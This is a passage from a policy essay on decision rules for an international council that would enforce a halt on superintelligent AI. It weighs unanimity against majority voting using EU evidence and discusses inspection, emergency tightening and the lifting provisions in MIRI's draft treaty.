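The EU estimate comes from a council that decides hundreds of mostly routine matters a year. The council has 27 members today but had between 10 and 12 for most of the years in the data. A halt body would differ from this council in several ways that affect how much the voting rule matters.

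Security stakes would probably enlarge the effect of the voting rule. Governments probably disagree more widely when they fear for their safety, and wide disagreement blocks more decisions under unanimity than under a supermajority. The vetoes in EU foreign policy and the long deadlock in the Conference on Disarmament are consistent with this. Members of a halt body might also never propose a tighter threshold if they expected a veto, which the EU data don't capture.

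Other differences would probably shrink it:

- **Few members that matter.** If only the United States and China can make the halt work, unanimity and majority rule come close to being the same rule.
- **No court.** An outvoted EU government usually complies, partly because the Court of Justice can rule against it. In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council itself judges violations, so an outvoted member has less reason to give way.
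- **No Commission.** Part of the advantage of majority voting in the EU probably comes from the Commission's control over proposals, which a halt body would lack. MIRI's technical body could propose changes to the thresholds, but each Council member could veto them.
- **Members able to leave.** A majority that fears losing a member, as the whaling commission lost Japan, will hesitate to use its votes. MIRI's draft tries to make leaving unattractive, since a departing state must give up its large clusters of AI chips and remains subject to military action if it starts building superintelligence. It is doubtful that the other members would enforce this against a nuclear power.
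- **The same question under any rule.** The 4.8 estimate probably includes some of the greater difficulty of the subjects that the EU keeps under unanimity. A halt body would face equally hard questions under either rule.

The effect of some other differences is unknown. The United States and China have many other disputes, including over trade and chips, and could exchange concessions across them. This would help them reach agreement under unanimity, but would also give each more to demand. A serious AI incident might speed up decisions, as crises have done in the EU, or convince each government that it needs to get ahead of the other. EU ministers can usually check each other's claims about a product standard, but members of a halt body may not know what happens in each other's data centres, and no voting rule would settle a dispute over facts that only one side can see.

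The 4.8 estimate is probably too high for a small council led by two great powers. It may be more accurate for a council with many influential members, if outvoted members comply.

### The case for a slow body

The main argument for making the halt hard to lift is that lifting it by mistake might be impossible to reverse. By Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, if one wrong decision could do enormous harm, a member should accept long delays to avoid being outvoted. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and they defend consensus because it protects the halt from "short-term pressures to relax thresholds". They suggest lifting it only after alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, has a years-long record of success. A council that takes two years to agree would not be a serious obstacle if the conditions for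 lifting the halt take longer than that to meet.

They also defend a slow process for major new restrictions, because overzealous officials could otherwise impose rules that inconvenience the public for little benefit. This argument applies to anyone who doubts that the danger is as great as MIRI believes, because they would also see a premature or excessive halt as a harmful mistake.

A slow body that requires unanimity may also get better compliance, because a government that has agreed to every decision has less excuse to ignore one. Researchers have little evidence, though, on whether governments carry out unanimous decisions more faithfully. Compliance matters more for a halt than for most treaties, because a single large secret project could defeat its purpose.

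### The case for a fast body

Fast decisions matter most when the halt has to be tightened. Scher and colleagues note that some advances come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. A council that took months to respond to the next such advance could leave dangerous training legal in the meantime.

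A slow body could also encourage members to act alone. MIRI's draft permits governments to sabotage or destroy AI hardware as a last resort if they have credible evidence of a violation. To discourage this, the draft gives a suspected government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough that other governments will wait for a ruling.

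The consensus rule weakens this plan. The whole Executive Council must agree to inspect a suspected site, so China and the United States could each block inspections at home. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which is when unilateral action is most likely. Unlike the other rules, this one would work better with a majority only if the suspected member could not vote. In the book's draft, a simple majority of 15 members can order an inspection, and the suspected member has only one vote.

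Delay in lifting the halt also has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt means giving up useful AI systems and could help authoritarian governments, and that leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement. If most members became convinced that a monitored project could proceed safely, a single government could still keep the halt in force. The others might then cheat or leave, which could end the halt in a less orderly way than an agreement would.

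### Different rules for tightening and lifting

The arguments for speed and caution are partly compatible, because the argument for speed is strongest when tightening restrictions and the argument for caution is strongest when lifting them. A body could let a simple majority add restrictions and require a high supermajority or unanimity to remove them. MIRI's draft makes temporary tightening easier through the Director-General's emergency power, but it makes permanent tightening as hard as lifting.

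If restrictions are easy to add and hard to remove, they could outlast their purpose. Governments that foresee this may oppose even a sensible first restriction or refuse to join. An expiry date reduces that risk, but it lets a single member block the renewal of a restriction that is still needed.

A compromise would be to let an emergency restriction last for, say, a year unless two thirds of the members vote to end it earlier. No single government could then cancel it, and none would have to fear that it was permanent. In a council of two, however, either government could keep a restriction on both for a year. The country that was behind might do this to stop its rival from pulling further ahead.

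Members would also disagree about what counts as tightening. Allowing a large training run to test safety methods would loosen the halt, but its supporters could argue that refusing it would increase the danger. The emergency clause in MIRI's draft has the same ambiguity. It lets the Director-General change thresholds when inaction poses a security risk, but does not specify that they can only be lowered. A Director-General who believed a secret project elsewhere was close to success could use the clause to raise them.
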